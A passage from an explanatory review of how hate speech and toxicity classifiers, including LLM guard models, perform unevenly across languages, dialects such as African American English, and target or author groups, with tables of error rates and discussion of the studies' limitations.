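In Arabic, the model flagged more than half of the sentences that merely mention a group, and nine out of ten of those that quote hate to oppose it. Arabic speakers who challenge abuse would therefore run a high risk of having their own posts removed. The model was trained on Spanish, yet it missed more than half of the hateful Spanish cases with slurs. The team concludes that the model flags too much in Arabic and Hindi and too little in Spanish and Polish, and that multilingual models may need to be calibrated separately for each language.

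The target group on which the model performed worst also differed by language. On templates that were identical except for the group, its lowest macro-F1 was for gay people in French (56.4), disabled people in Italian (64.4) and Black people in Mandarin (66.7). An audit of group bias in one language therefore can't replace an audit in another.

*Multilingual HateCheck* suggests that transfer works best between related languages, since the XLM-R model did well in French and badly in Arabic and Hindi. Mandarin is an exception, with the highest macro-F1 of all (71.5) despite being unrelated to the training languages. Script and dialect may matter as much as relatedness. The Hindi cases are written in Latin letters, and XLM-R saw little Hindi in that form during pretraining. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian dialect.

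### Five systems against native speakers

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used the English and multilingual sets to compare five openly available systems. Two are the keyword filter and the XLM-R-large toxicity classifier from the earlier sections. The other three are guard models, LLMs that screen requests to other LLMs. They are Qwen3Guard in two sizes (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion parameters), which was trained in 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

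The researchers measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above harmless contrast cases. They left out abuse of individuals and other unprotected targets, which a safety system might reasonably flag. For comparison, they calculated how well individual annotators had labelled the same cases when the sets were built. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases labelled hateful and the share of harmless cases labelled harmless:

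balanced accuracy = [(1 − m) + (1 − f)] / 2,

where m is the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. For a judge who only answers yes or no, balanced accuracy equals AUC, so the two can stand side by side.

| Language | XLM-R classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
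| Italian | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

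The keyword filter did no better than chance, scoring 0.43 to 0.53, and the XLM-R classifier did only slightly better. The test is hard for both because swear words appear only in some of the harmless cases.

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French. These are weak evidence of how well the systems handle French, because the annotators labelled 55% of the harmless French cases as hateful and so were easy to match. In English, the annotators were unusually hard to match, because the English set kept only cases where most of them agreed with the label. Without English, 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still did reliably worse than the annotators.

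The guard models were also used outside their intended task. Their developers built them to judge requests to an LLM under a broad safety policy, so a sentence that quotes hate speech may count as unsafe even when the sentence condemns that speech.

### Why larger models helped some languages more

The average AUC in nine languages was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard had the same low scores in both languages. The gap between the best and worst language was 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

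The experiment doesn't establish why. Annotators reached 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the cases are readable. PolyGuard's training data includes both languages, so training on them isn't enough. Sabadin and colleagues note that the multilingual training data of such guard models relies heavily on machine translation from English. One likely reason is that translation software normally produces standard Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari script, while the test uses Egyptian Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters. The three guard models could also share a weakness, since they all come from the Qwen family of LLMs. Rewriting the Hindi cases in Devanagari and running the same models again would be an easy way to test the first explanation.

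PolyGuard missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic cases, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi, and the evidence for this difference is good. It also flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language, but the evidence that it flags harmless Arabic more often is weak. Its false-positive rates differed across languages by 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6.

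Gaps this large can arise by chance because the test has few templates. If a classifier treated all versions of a template alike, the roughly 140 implicit-hate cases in each language would provide no more information than 20 independent cases, and a miss rate near 50% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 22 points instead of 8. Filling the templates with more group names would add cases without fixing this problem, so the writers would have to produce new sentences.

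### How a poorly read language can look well treated

The keyword filter had no false positives in romanised Hindi because it flagged nothing there. The guard models show a milder form of this effect. The table compares error rates in Hindi with the range in the other ten languages.

| System | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Harmless flagged, others | Hateful missed, Hindi | Hateful missed, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
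| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 22.7% | 40.0–49.9% | 72.1% | 15.0–49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.9% | 23.0–31.1% | 77.1% | 8.6–63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 56.7% | 58.9–69.0% | 40.0% | 0.7–15.9% |
| XLM-R classifier | 57.7% | 39.1–61.8% | 18.6% | 18.6–54.3% |

All three guard models flagged the smallest share of harmless cases in Hindi, but they missed the largest share of hateful ones. The large Qwen3Guard missed more than three-quarters of the implicit hate.

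The XLM-R classifier missed far fewer of the offensive cases, so software can detect offensive language in romanised Hindi. But it also flagged most of the harmless cases, so it still doesn't distinguish the two well.

### Hindi mixed with English

In *HateCheckHIn*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at how Hindi speakers write online. Most of their 5,884 cases are in Devanagari and follow the original English tests, while 1,130 mix languages or scripts in six ways. The researchers tested two mBERT models, each fine-tuned on a different set of Hindi posts (A and B in the table), and the December 2021 version of Perspective. All the cases in the table are hateful, so the figures are recall.

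| How the case is written | mBERT, set A | mBERT, set B | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 69.1% | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| English in Devanagari | 12.6% | 1.1% | 23.7% |
| English, then Hindi in Devanagari | 49.3% | 46.7% | 66.0% |
| English, then Hindi in Latin letters | 5.0% | 65.0% | 46.3% |

The model trained on set A caught 69% of the hateful cases in Devanagari but none of the 310 in romanised Hindi. The model trained on set B caught 59% of the romanised cases. Both started from the same encoder and used the same training settings, so the labelled posts must account for most of the difference. Writing a single slur in the other script could also be enough to make a system miss a hateful sentence. When only the slur in a Devanagari sentence was in Latin letters, the three systems caught between 19% and 34% of cases.

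None of the 1,130 mixed cases is harmless, so a model that flagged everything in Latin letters would get a perfect score on the romanised cases. The 59% may therefore reflect some understanding of romanised Hindi or just a tendency to flag unfamiliar text. Adding harmless sentences in the same mixed styles would show which.

### Southeast Asian languages

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, wrote similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Experts in each country chose the protected groups based on its laws. These groups include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam and vulnerable workers in Thailand. LLMs drafted translations of 655 English templates, and native speakers chose among them, corrected them or wrote their own. Three annotators then checked 16,415 of the resulting cases, and the team kept the 13,579 that all three found natural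 and gave the intended label.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for four of the twelve LLMs tested, and the average for all twelve. The team did not fine-tune any of the models.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Qwen | 73.9 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| Pangea | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |
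| Average of 12 models | 74.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 |

Ng and colleagues report that accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, which is true on average, but the four best models all did worst in Thai. (In their introduction they name Vietnamese as the lowest, but it has the highest average.) Tagalog seems to be hard mainly for models that have seen little of it. Pangea's multilingual pretraining did not include Tagalog, and fine-tuning on labelled posts, 5,000 of them in Tagalog, raised its Tagalog score from 53.8 to 67.8.

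In Ng and colleagues' tests, the four best models had the four smallest gaps between languages, from 6.5 to 8.8 points, compared with 20.2 for Pangea. Sabadin and colleagues found that stronger models widen the gap, but they used a different measure and compared two sizes of one model, while Ng and colleagues compared different model families. Whether a stronger model helps the worst-served language probably depends on what its developers added to the training data along with the extra parameters.

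Fine-tuning did not help everywhere. In Indonesian, it lowered the score of one model, Ministral, from 66.5 to 56.5. Ng and colleagues blame the mix of labels, since only 29% of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, compared with half of those in Tagalog and Vietnamese. Counter-speech was among the hardest tests in every language. Fine-tuning improved results on it, but many models still got more than half of these cases wrong.

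The team also had an LLM write 19,802 further cases in a more casual style. These are cheaper but less reliable. In samples of 100 per language, only 61 of the Tagalog cases and 80 of the Vietnamese ones met all the quality criteria. The score of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, dropped to 74.8 on the LLM-written Tagalog cases, but because many of those cases are flawed, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to errors by the model.

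Neither set deliberately includes posts that mix Tagalog and English, though such mixing is common in the Philippines. Ng and colleagues leave mixed-language posts for later work.

### "I am Muslim" in English, German and Italian

For *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) tested classifiers for bias against ethnic, religious and other groups. Researchers built nine classifiers, three each in English, German and Italian. In each language, the simplest counted words and ignored their order, the second used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words relate to one another), and the third used a pretrained language model. The researchers filled nine sentence templates with the names of different groups, and the classifiers made over 110,000 predictions on the resulting sentences.

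The three classifiers in each language estimated the probability that a plainly harmless sentence was offensive. The table shows the average of their estimates, with the highest in brackets. The German and Italian figures are for the masculine forms.

| Sentence | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am Christian | 5% (9%) | 21% (48%) | 34% (59%) |
| I am Buddhist | 11% (23%) | 18% (48%) | 30% (46%) |
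| I am Jewish | 33% (86%) | 18% (49%) | 67% (95%) |
| I am Muslim | 72% (94%) | 23% (49%) | 78% (94%) |

At a threshold of 0.5, two of the three English classifiers would flag "I am Muslim", while none of the German ones would flag any of these sentences. FRA's press release warns that algorithms may flag "I am Muslim" or "I am Jewish", but doesn't mention that the result depended on the language.

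Across all the templates, though, the German classifiers flagged harmless sentences more often than the English ones did. The word "refugee" caused the most errors, which an audit covering only religious groups would have missed. The classifier built on a pretrained model flagged nearly every sentence containing the word.

The words that triggered false alarms also helped the classifiers catch abuse. In English, the classifiers wrongly flagged 60% of harmless sentences about Muslims, but missed only about 11% to 20% of offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people or Jews. They missed about half of the offensive sentences about most other groups. One Italian classifier rated a call to kill all Africans as almost certainly offensive and the same call against Europeans as almost certainly not offensive.

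Comparing the three designs within a language helps show where the bias comes from. In English, the word-counting classifier gave "I am Jewish" a score of 9% and the one built on a pretrained model gave it 86%, so most of the bias came from outside the labelled tweets. In Italian, the pretrained model instead lowered the sentence's score, which had been very high. Error rates also varied with grammatical gender. The Italian classifier with word embeddings wrongly flagged 63% of harmless sentences with masculine nouns and 55% of those with feminine nouns. With a pretrained model, the rates were 27% and 40%.

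The experiment is weaker evidence about the languages themselves. The English and German classifiers learned from tweets collected by researchers, while the Italian classifier learned from data from an Amnesty International project on the treatment of women and LGBT people. FRA attributes the higher Italian scores to the training data. FRA also tested separate classifiers for each language, so the results don't show how a single multilingual model would behave.

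### When the choice of cases creates the gap

A difference in scores can come from the test items, even when researchers have written them with care. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, demonstrated this with groups in the English HateCheck. They ran four current LLMs on all the cases and then on 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups. For each group, they calculated an excess error:

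excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six).

One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points and could plausibly be close to zero. Most of the original difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups and which accounted for eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people.

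Some differences remained after the check. The model Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

Comparisons between languages are also distorted when the languages have different kinds of test cases. The English cases that Sabadin and colleagues used include reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, which the cases for the other ten languages lack. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs, compared with 41% of all harmless English cases, so the reclaimed slurs raise its English false-positive rate somewhat. Comparing languages only on the tests they all share would remove part of the distortion.

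*Multilingual HateCheck* adapted the English cases instead of translating them, so its sentences are not equivalent across languages. Closely matched translations would allow researchers to calculate an excess error for each language, as Wang and Song did for each group. But literal translations can sound unnatural, and the right label can change with the culture. A good compromise would be to have native speakers of every language review a shared core of sentences, and to report results on that core separately from those on locally written cases.

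### Artificial text and remembered answers

Cases in *Multilingual HateCheck* average 8.5 words, and each has one intended label. They lack the earlier messages, pictures and knowledge of the speaker that moderators often need. Seven in ten cases are hateful, a proportion that few platforms have. The false-positive rates above come from sentences written to resemble hate, so they are a poor guide to how often a classifier flags ordinary conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* recommends using the cases alongside real posts, because they can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but can't prove that it works well in general.

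The English cases have been public since 2021 and the multilingual ones since 2022, so newer models may have seen them in training. All four LLMs that Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 on the English set, and some of that accuracy could come from memorization. If the English cases have circulated more widely than the Polish or Hindi ones, memorization would also make the gap between languages look larger than it is.

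Disclosing a model's training data only partly shows whether the model was trained on the test cases. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, list all 36 English datasets on which they fine-tuned an LLM for hate speech tasks, and HateCheck is not among them. But they started from Qwen3, and the list doesn't cover Qwen3's pretraining data. Using new cases that researchers keep private until the test would rule out memorised answers, but it would also make the results harder for others to check.

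## Differences between dialects and groups within one language

A classifier can perform well on English overall and still perform worse for some English speakers than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The sentences mean the same thing, and the second is ordinary African American English, a dialect used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people.

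### How a dialect comes to be over-flagged

The problem usually starts before training, when researchers collect posts. To build a widely used dataset of 24,783 tweets in 2017, Thomas Davidson and colleagues first searched for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, explain that some of these terms are common in casual African American English, so the dialect is over-represented in the dataset.

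Annotators then judge each tweet without knowing who wrote it, and they may not know the dialect. Founta and others published a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets in 2018, and 48% of its annotators lived in Venezuela. Ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

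The classifier learns whatever predicts the labels. Sap and colleagues measured how strongly dialect correlates with the labels in two datasets. To estimate dialect, they used a model trained on millions of geotagged tweets to identify words common in neighbourhoods with more Black or White residents. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and about 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

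The dialect still correlates with the "hateful" and "abusive" labels after tweets containing one particular word are removed. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets with the form of the N-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use in a friendly way, the dialect's correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but its correlation with "abusive" rose slightly.

Classifiers can learn that a rude word is often harmless if they see enough harmless examples of it. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the four systems in the original English HateCheck study classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but recognised only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs as harmless.

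### African American English in early classifiers

Sap and colleagues trained a small neural classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back from training. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose wording resembles that of tweets from mostly White neighbourhoods.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson data: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson data: non-offensive tweets labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
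| Davidson data: offensive or hateful tweets labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta data: non-abusive tweets labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier wrongly flagged almost half of the African American English tweets that annotators had labelled not offensive. Its accuracy on the dialect was still high, because annotators had labelled most of the tweets offensive and it flagged nearly all of those. A test that measured only accuracy would therefore have suggested that the classifier favoured the dialect.

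The true false-positive rate was probably higher than 46.3%. If annotators mislabelled some harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the classifier's false positives on those tweets were counted as correct.

Davidson and colleagues used more datasets and a simpler method, training a word-counting classifier on each of five English datasets. They then ran each classifier on samples from 1.1 million "Black-aligned" and 14.5 million "White-aligned" tweets. The table shows the share of tweets given each label.

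| Training data and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem data, but the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as White-aligned ones. Expert annotators therefore don't guarantee a fairer classifier. The only label applied more often to White-aligned tweets was racism in the Waseem and Hovy classifier, which assigned it to 0.3% of White-aligned tweets and 0.1% of Black-aligned ones.

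### Bias or different content?

Nobody had labelled the tweets in that second experiment, so its results are flag rates, not false-positive rates. If the two groups of tweets differed in how much abuse they contained, even a perfect classifier would flag them at different rates. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) gives some reason for caution, because it found two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with African American English.

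Davidson and colleagues checked this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the N-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech and 41.8% as offensive. For White-aligned tweets, the figures were 64.5% and 34.7%. The classifier therefore flagged over 99% of the tweets containing the word in both groups, but the word appeared 15 times as often in Black-aligned tweets (2.25% against 0.15%).

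Even so, a few swear words can't explain most of the gap. The same classifier gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of White-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 points. Based on how often each group used them, the N-word form and "bitch", the other word in the experiment, could account for at most about 3.5 of those points. The rest must come from other words, but the experiment can't show how many of those are insults and how many are harmless features of the dialect.

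Inferring dialect with a program is also a weakness, because that program and the offensive-language classifier may rely on the same words. Sap and colleagues avoided this by using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson data gave tweets by Black authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for White authors. On another collection, where dialect was inferred, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. A smaller gap for self-reported race makes sense, since many Black authors don't write in the dialect all the time.

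### What annotators did when they knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also had three separate groups of annotators rate the same 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, so content could not explain differences between the groups' ratings. Each tweet received five ratings per group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect a program had assigned to it, and a third saw the tweet with the author's likely race. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive.

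| What annotators saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information clearly lowered the share of tweets that annotators thought could offend someone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether tweets offended the annotators themselves.

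Besides the dialect label, annotators were given instructions saying that the N-word form and the suffix "-ass" are usually harmless in African American English. Some of the effect may therefore come from following a rule rather than recognising a dialect. About three-quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so how much it would improve is unknown from this experiment.

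### Newer models

More recent tests have found similar patterns, though few of them use models built for offensive language. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used English toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. The median for African American English was about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets caused much of the difference. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and inferred their dialect from their words, so the study has the same weaknesses as the early ones.

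Comparing two versions of the same text is more convincing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models, which score chatbot answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences, using both machine-translated and human-written dialect text. The models' accuracy at predicting these preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English than for mainstream White English.

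Errors by emotion classifiers may show how some harmless posts get mistaken for hostile ones. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English than in general American English. GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from 2024, missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in African American English.

### Five language models and 60 varieties

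In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) studied dialects beyond those of English. They asked five LLMs to rate the toxicity of 380 sentences in 60 language varieties, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). They grouped the varieties into 10 clusters, such as Arabic, Finnish and Kurdish. The sentences came from ToxiGen, an English dataset of machine-written statements with human toxicity ratings.

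The researchers measured three kinds of consistency:

- Human consistency compares the LLM's rating of every version of a sentence with the human rating of the English original.
- Multilingual consistency compares the LLM's ratings of the standard varieties, one per cluster, with their average.
- Dialectal consistency compares its rating of each dialect version with its rating of the standard version in the same cluster.

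All three use the same calculation. If Δ_ij is the difference for version j of sentence i, and m is the number of versions, then

D_i = √[(1/m) Σ_j Δ_ij²]

consistency = 1 − (average of D_i) / 4,

where 4 is the largest possible difference on the scale. Dialectal consistency is then averaged over the clusters. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | Human | Multilingual | Dialectal | Sentences used |
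|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 380 |
| Mistral Nemo | 68.6 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 61 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 324 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.7 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 380 |
| Gemma 3 | 64.1 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 13 |

GPT-4.1's dialectal score of 90.8 means that its ratings of dialect and standard versions typically differed by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Qwen's ratings differed by about 0.7 points. Gemma's scores mean little because it gave a usable answer in all 60 varieties for only 13 sentences.

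Consistency also isn't accuracy. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model across languages and dialects, was the furthest from the human ratings.

The direction of the changes is more useful for moderation. Faisal and colleagues counted how often sentences that each model had rated 1 or 2 in standard English received a higher rating in other varieties.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Arabic dialects | Standard Finnish | Finnish dialects |
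|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.6% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 14.0% | 25.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 26.2% | 19.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.7% | 20.6% | 19.9% | 48.6% |

Every model raised its rating more often for the dialects than for the standard language. Chance can't easily explain this difference. Some increases are bound to occur by chance, because a sentence with a very low rating has more room to move up than down, but this applies to the standard language too.

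Ratings of toxic sentences show that the models fail in different ways. Of the sentences Qwen rated 4 or 5 in English, 46% got a lower rating in standard Finnish and 63% did in the dialects, so Qwen became worse at telling toxic from harmless text. For LLaMA, that share was 49% in standard Finnish and 32% in the dialects, which looks more like a general upward shift in its scores. A separate threshold for dialect posts could help with LLaMA's problem but not with Qwen's.

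Almost all the dialect text is artificial, which limits these conclusions. Translation software produced the Arabic varieties, and an LLM revised translations that seemed to have lost meaning. Rule-based software turned standard English into 10 dialects, and another conversion tool produced 23 Finnish dialects. The only human dialect speech came from one Bengali speaker in Dhaka, who rephrased sentences aloud for speech-recognition software to transcribe.

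Artificial text could make the differences between dialects look smaller or larger than they are. In Arabic, GPT-4.1's similarity to the human ratings ranged only from 56.4 in Moroccan to 59.5 in northern Levantine, with standard Arabic at 58.4. The model may work well on Arabic dialects, or the translation software may have produced dialect text that is too close to the standard. In Finnish, the large changes could come from unnatural sentences. Two bilingual annotators gave English sentences and machine-translated Bengali ones almost the same average rating (2.51 and 2.46), but they did not rate the dialect versions.

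*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, offers a possible way to separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar text. It adds random typos to a standard English prompt until the prompt is as different from the original as the dialect version is, as measured by an embedding model. If a filter still blocks the dialect version more often than the typo version, unfamiliar spelling is an unlikely explanation. The audit also tests Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic, but an LLM wrote those prompts too.

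Real posts avoid the problem of artificial text but have other problems. In *AfriHate*, for example, classifiers had far more training posts in Moroccan Arabic than in Algerian Arabic, so the gap in scores between the two is poor evidence about the dialects.

### Author groups in five languages

To check whether a classifier treats groups of authors equally in several languages, researchers calculate each group's error rates within a language and then compare the size of the gap across languages. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, did this for English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They measured the gaps with equality differences:

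FPED = Σ_d |f_d − f|

FNED = Σ_d |m_d − m|,

where f and m are the overall false-positive and miss rates, and f_d and m_d are the rates for group d. Huang and colleagues divided authors into only two groups at a time, such as younger and older. The overall rate then lies between the two groups' rates, so each equality difference is simply the gap between them.

The table shows the gaps between younger and older authors for one of the classifiers, a recurrent neural network. The last column is an estimate based on the size of each dataset.

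| Language | Gap in miss rate | Gap in false-positive rate | Hateful test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1 points | 11.8 points | about 4,600 |
| Italian | 4.2 | 18.5 | about 170 |
| Polish | 33.5 | 8.9 | about 150 |
| Portuguese | 7.9 | 4.5 | about 60 |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 8.3 | about 290 |

All the Polish tweets come from 86 users, so a few unusual accounts could explain why Polish seems to have by far the largest gap between groups in the share of hateful tweets missed. In Portuguese, about 60 hateful tweets are split between two age groups. If the classifier missed half of them, chance alone would produce an average gap of around 10 points, so the measured gap of 7.9 points is no evidence of bias.

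The false-positive gaps in English and Italian are too large to be due to chance, but they may not come from the authors' age. Huang and colleagues built the English data from several datasets with different labelling rules. If one dataset had older authors and stricter labels, that alone could create a false-positive gap between age groups.

They also tested mBERT in the four languages other than English. It had the smallest combined age gap in three of them, but its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.52, so it hardly distinguished hateful tweets from harmless ones.

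Huang and colleagues inferred users' age, gender and race from profile photos with Face++, a commercial image-recognition service, and their country from profile locations. They did not use the tweets for this, so that the same words could not affect both the group a user was assigned to and the classifier's output. In a sample of 50 users per language, Face++ agreed with human annotators on 83% of ages, 88% of races and 94% of genders. The annotators also judged from photos, so these figures measure agreement about users' appearance, not their actual identities.

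Random mistakes in assigning authors to groups make bias look smaller than it is. If 17% of the authors assigned to each of two equally large groups really belonged to the other, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.6. Mistakes that are more common for some groups could make the gap look either larger or smaller.

The method of inferring authors' race can even reverse a finding. In the English data, the N-word and "bitch" were more strongly associated with White authors than with others, the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage of not inferring race from the text. The difference may also arise because their "non-White" group combines Black, Asian and Latino authors. That group's most typical words included "feminism" and "feminists", which suggests that the topics differed too.

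### Group disparity in XLM-R itself

Differences between groups could already exist in the encoder before anyone trains it on offensive posts. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) tested this in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* by having people and models fill in the same blanks. They took 100 sentences from European Parliament proceedings available in English, French, German and Spanish, and removed one word from each. Each language had 60 participants, split equally into four groups by gender and by whether they were native speakers. Each participant filled in 10 sentences.

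The researchers then checked how often XLM-R's most probable word matched each group's answers. They defined group disparity as the standard deviation of the four groups' scores.

| Language | Native men | Native women | Non-native men | Non-native women | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.7% | 24.0% | 15.0% | 13.1% | 4.4 |
| French | 16.7% | 17.3% | 11.4% | 12.7% | 2.6 |
| English | 16.7% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 20.0% | 1.8 |
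| Spanish | 13.3% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 0.8 |

Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard conclude that XLM-R is not equally fair in all four languages. The evidence is thin because each group gave only about 150 answers per language. With samples that small, a disparity of about 2.5 points would appear by chance even if XLM-R matched all four groups equally well. Only the German disparity is noticeably larger, and that result is borderline. The German gap is mainly between native and non-native speakers, not between men and women.

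The task also differs greatly from moderation because the sentences are formal and none needs an offensive label. Fine-tuning could remove or enlarge any disparity. The study is a reason to check groups separately in each language, but we can't use it to predict whose posts a classifier will flag.

### Groups that posts are about

Classifiers can also make more errors on posts about some groups than on posts about others, whoever writes them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in English in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

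Pinned AUC allows a comparison that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the ordinary AUC on a test set where half the posts are about one group and half are drawn at random from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, pinned AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across eight groups for OpenAI's service and from 0.41 to 0.76 for Google's.

Hartmann and colleagues note that such comparisons are valid only if every group's posts are correctly labeled and similarly difficult to classify. Swapping group names in otherwise identical sentences, as in the template tests described earlier, avoids the need for either condition.

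Testing a classifier for bias by swapping group terms is harder in some languages than in English. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compiled 85 Dutch terms for social groups and swapped them in 2,649 real posts. Dutch adjectives change their endings, so automatic swaps produced errors such as "jong" where the grammar requires "jonge" ("young"). Other swaps were grammatical but absurd, such as replacing "Dutch" with "Latina" in a phrase about speaking Dutch. If researchers used the same procedure in English and Dutch without removing such sentences, some of the apparent bias in Dutch could be the classifier's reaction to ungrammatical or absurd sentences.

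## Results on random samples of posts and on platforms

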